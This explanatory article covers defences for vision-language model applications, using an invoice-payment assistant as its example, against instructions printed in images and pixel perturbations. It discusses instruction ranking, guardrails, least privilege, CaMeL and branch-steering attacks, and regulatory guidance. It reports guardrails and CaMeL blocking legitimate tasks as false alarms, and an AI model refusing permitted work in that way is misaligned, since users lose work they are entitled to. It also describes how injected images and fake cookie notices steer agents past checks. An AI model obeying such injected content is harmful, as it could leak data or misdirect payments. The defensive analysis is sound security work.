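Fooling a VLM gains an attacker little if the software around it limits what the model's output can trigger. For example, a company's suppliers might send photographs of their invoices to an assistant built on a VLM, which reads the account number and amount and passes them to a payment program. An attacker could print an instruction on an invoice, such as one to email the company's supplier list to an outside address. An attacker could also alter the pixels so that the model misreads the account number and the program pays a stranger, or so that the model reads 1,280 euros as 7,280.

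If attackers send 1,000 such images and a filter stops 95 percent of them, 50 still reach the model. The damage those 50 do depends on the model's training, its instructions, and what the application allows the model to do.

### Training the model to rank instructions

Besides safety training, developers can train a model on an instruction hierarchy, which gives some sources of instructions priority over others. Japan's communications ministry, 総務省, recommends both. The developer ranks the system prompt highest, trains the model on conversations in which sources conflict, and rewards replies that follow the higher-ranking source. If the system prompt only allows the assistant to read out invoice fields, and an invoice contains an instruction to send an email, the right reply gives the fields and ignores the instruction.

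This can work against instructions printed in a picture, as long as the model has learned to give words on an invoice as little authority as words on a web page. It can't help against pixel changes that make the model read 1,280 as 7,280, because they produce a wrong number rather than an instruction the model could ignore.

Even for text, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns that training of this kind gives no formal guarantee and remains vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Developers therefore need to measure how well the ranking withstands attacks. In its published comments on the draft by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, Cisco asked for tools to measure this. The ministry instead kept its list of existing Japanese tools. It also mentions an online game through which Japan's National Institute of Informatics collected about 58,000 attack attempts,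 of which 8,911 succeeded.

### System prompts and labels on outside data

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can write the system prompt. The ministry suggests using the prompt to tell the model to treat input as data, not commands, and to list forbidden operations and specify how to refuse. It also advises developers to keep passwords and access keys out of the prompt. If only the payment program holds the bank credentials, no image can make the model reveal them.

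Developers can also label outside material so that the model treats it with more caution. The ministry's sample format has one section for the user's request, which the model should trust, and another for data from websites, databases and similar sources. An invoice photograph doesn't fit neatly into either section, because an employee uploads it but an outsider wrote the invoice. If the developer puts every upload in the trusted section, an instruction printed on the invoice is labeled as if it came from the employee.

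The consulting firm PwC asked Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) to mention attacks through files that users upload to services that accept images. The ministry said its existing example of a doctored file on the web can cover a file that a user downloads and then uploads. By that reasoning, the invoice counts as outside data.

The ministry also suggests rating each source's trustworthiness, for instance high for government announcements and low for anonymous forums. For an invoice, the rating should depend on how the file arrived, since anyone can print a supplier's name on one.

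As with training, labels may make the model less likely to follow a printed instruction, but they do nothing about a misread amount.

### Guardrails on what goes in and out

Guardrails can check the user's prompt, the material the system fetches, and the model's output. The ministry describes two kinds. A blocklist searches for forbidden words, which is fast but misses attacks that nobody anticipated. A second language model can judge the meaning of a text, but it makes mistakes and slows the system down. The ministry therefore prefers to combine the two.

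A text filter misses words in an image unless another program extracts them first, and it can't detect a pixel perturbation. Even with perfect text extraction, a filter can't easily tell an honest supplier's "Please note our new bank details" from a fraudster's.

A guardrail model that accepts pictures can look for instructions printed in them itself. But an image that fools the main model may also fool the guardrail, as happened to the checking model in tests by Wu and colleagues.

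Output checks don't depend on whether the attack used words or pixels. They can stop a reply that contains the supplier list. But a payment of 7,280 euros to a real supplier looks normal unless the check compares it with another record.

Stricter guardrails also block more legitimate work. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, told the ministry about a trial in which a harassment detector flagged every legitimate exchange about a business's own content. The association asked for guardrails that companies can adjust to each use.

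### Limits on what the application can do

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the permissions it needs. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications applies this to the orchestrator, the program that carries out the model's requests in other systems. In the ministry's example, a model writes a command to delete every file on a computer, and the command fails if the orchestrator has no administrator rights.

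The invoice assistant needs to look up suppliers and request payments. It doesn't need to send emails or change the supplier register, so the developer can withhold both permissions.

Fixed formats for tool calls restrict the model further. The payment program can require a supplier number from the register, an invoice number and an amount within a set range, and reject anything else. If the program takes the account number from the register, it doesn't matter whether the model misreads the account number in the photograph.

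These limits work as well against image attacks as against text attacks, because they apply however the attacker fooled the model. But an attacker can still misuse whatever the application permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is allowed to send email, which an attacker can use to leak data in a plausible message. Similarly, an attacker can still trick the invoice assistant into overpaying a registered supplier.

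Asking the employee to confirm a payment can catch this if the screen shows the photograph next to the proposed amount. Faint pixel changes don't alter what a person reads, so the employee sees 1,280 in the photograph and 7,280 in the payment. If the screen shows only the model's summary, the summary and the payment both show 7,280, and the employee can't see the error. Employees who have to confirm every small payment may stop checking carefully, so it makes sense to ask mainly about large or unusual ones.

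### What happens to the 50 images

Suppose that 20 of the 50 images contain the printed instruction about the supplier list, 15 change the account number and 15 change the amount. The table shows how many images could still do harm after each barrier. The numbers are invented, except for the zeros, which follow from the design.

| Barrier | Printed instruction | Wrong account | Wrong amount | Total left |
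|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Training, system prompt and labels | 8 | 15 | 15 | 38 |
| No permission to send email | 0 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Account number taken from the register | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Amount compared with the purchase order | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Confirmation by an employee | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two successes in 1,000 make a rate of 0.2 percent, but this holds only for this particular mix of images. In general, the chance of getting past several barriers is

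*P*(past all) = *P*(past 1) · *P*(past 2, given past 1) · *P*(past 3, given past 1 and 2) · …

Developers often know only how well each barrier works when tested alone. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates to estimate how many attacks get past all of them assumes that the barriers fail independently. Suppose one text filter stops 95 percent of attacks and another stops 90 percent. If they fail independently, about 5 of 1,000 attack images will get past both. But if both filters use the same software to extract text, the 50 images that get past the first may all get past the second.

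The calculation is even less reliable if the attackers adapt. After some failures, they may give up on emails and account numbers and send only images that change the amount. If they have also learned to get past the filter, all 1,000 images reach the later barriers. In the table, 2 out of 15 such images got through, so about 133 would succeed. If the attackers also keep each overcharge small enough to pass the purchase-order check, only the employee is left. The employee missed 2 out of 5, so 400 would succeed.

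Losses that would require a permission the assistant doesn't have stay at zero, because no image can make it use that permission. Developers can limit the remaining losses with similar restrictions. If the payment program pays out at most 2,000 euros a day without a manager's approval, attackers can't take more than that in a day, however many of their images fool the model. The money also goes to a registered supplier, so the company knows whom to ask for it back.

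### Separating instructions from data with CaMeL

In the design so far, one model receives both the employee's request and the attacker's picture. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), divides the work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the design in detail. Applied to the invoice assistant, it would work as follows:

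1. A planning model receives the request "Pay this invoice", but not the photograph. It writes a short program that reads the invoice, looks up the supplier and sends the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. When it has to read the invoice, it gives the photograph to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return values in a fixed form, such as a name and an amount.
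3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
4. Before each tool call, a rule written in advance checks the labels and allows or blocks the call.

The instruction to email the supplier list reaches only the second model. That model can't send email, and the program has no step that sends it, so all 20 of those images fail even if they fool the model completely.

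Misread values need the rules in step 4. Nikolaou and colleagues give one for payments, which in words is:

always: if the program calls "send money", neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source

This rule would stop all 30 images that change the account or the amount. But it would also block every legitimate invoice, because those amounts come from photographs too. The company could have employees type in the amount, which would make the assistant much less useful. Or it could allow amounts that roughly match a purchase order, and accept that a supplier can overcharge slightly.

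### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an agent uses tools for office work, messaging, banking and travel. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its security guarantee in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in the benchmark.

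CaMeL can lose more utility in other setups. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 97 AgentDojo tasks with a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attacks, and it completed 49. They didn't run an undefended agent for comparison, and many of the failures came from poor plans rather than security rules. But CaMeL and their own extended version each blocked 17 tasks as unsafe, and because there was no attacker, these were all false alarms in practice. Payments are evidently hard for this design, since six of the 17 blocked tasks were among the 16 banking tasks, and CaMeL completed only six of those 16.

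Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any of it runs. For example, a company could require a confirmation step before every payment. If some path through the plan skips that step, the checker returns the path and the planning model tries again. This avoids starting a plan that a rule would block halfway through, but it doesn't make the model any better at reading the invoice.

### The same design on a computer screen

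Handling an invoice takes only a few predictable steps. An agent that works through a screen has to deal with whatever appears there, but CaMeL's planning model isn't allowed to see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write branches in advance for likely situations, such as a cookie notice covering the page. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

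They report that the system, when allowed five attempts per task, kept up to 57 percent of the performance of a leading model on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Of 109 tasks that an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected system completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The first attempt matters most for an agent that makes payments, because a wrong payment may be hard to undo.

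They also report a 19 percent improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model. That figure compares three attempts by the protected version with apparently only one by the undefended model. On the first attempt, the protected version completed 51 tasks and the undefended model completed 60. The protected version also used 1.88 times as many tokens.

A picture on the screen can't add an action to the plan, but it can influence which branch the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, so the agent clicked on it and opened the attacker's website. In another, pixel changes in an advertisement made the vision model return the wrong place to click. The researchers tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and asking a second VLM to check the first, but both attacks could get past these checks.

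The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if its plan skipped confirmation for invoices with an approval stamp. An attacker could then alter the pixels of an invoice image so that the model reports a stamp.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which enforces permissions on an agent's web requests and tool calls. With an approved map of a website, it can permit one operation on the site and forbid another. These checks don't rely on the model's view of the screen. The paper leaves open how to check the meaning of free text or detect harmful effects hidden behind a valid request.

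### What official guidance asks for

総務省 includes a table showing which attacks each measure helps against. For indirect prompt injection, it recommends every type of measure described above, from safety training to limited permissions. For direct injection, it recommends all of these except checking outside data. It warns that no combination can remove the threat entirely.

None of these measures is specific to images. The ministry's two worked examples are chatbots that answer questions, and neither makes payments. The ministry left agents out of the guideline but included systems that follow a plan fixed in advance, so whether the guideline covers the invoice assistant depends on the assistant's design. Cisco objected that excluding agents contradicts the ministry's own warning about the new threats they bring.

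In its current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published in March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that developers assume prompt injection can succeed. NIST suggests designing applications for this, for example by using several models with different permissions. CaMeL follows the same approach.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its 2025 list of risks for LLM applications. Its recommendations include least privilege, human approval for risky actions and keeping outside content separate. It has since published a separate list for agents. The security company Palo Alto Networks cited that list when it urged the ministry to cover agents.

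Of the four, only Article 15 of the EU AI Act is legally binding. It requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

| Guidance | Instructions printed in an image | Pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese guideline, 2026 | General measures against indirect injection | Two defences for classifiers, with a warning that they may not work on VLMs |
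| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | General advice on prompt injection | Adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, mainly for predictive models |
| OWASP list, 2025 | Describes instructions hidden in images and calls for more research on defences | No specific measure |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | General duty to resist manipulation by outsiders | Names adversarial examples but prescribes no method |

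An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 15 would probably cover a VLM that reads scanned CVs and ranks the applicants, but probably not the assistant, because paying invoices isn't a listed use.
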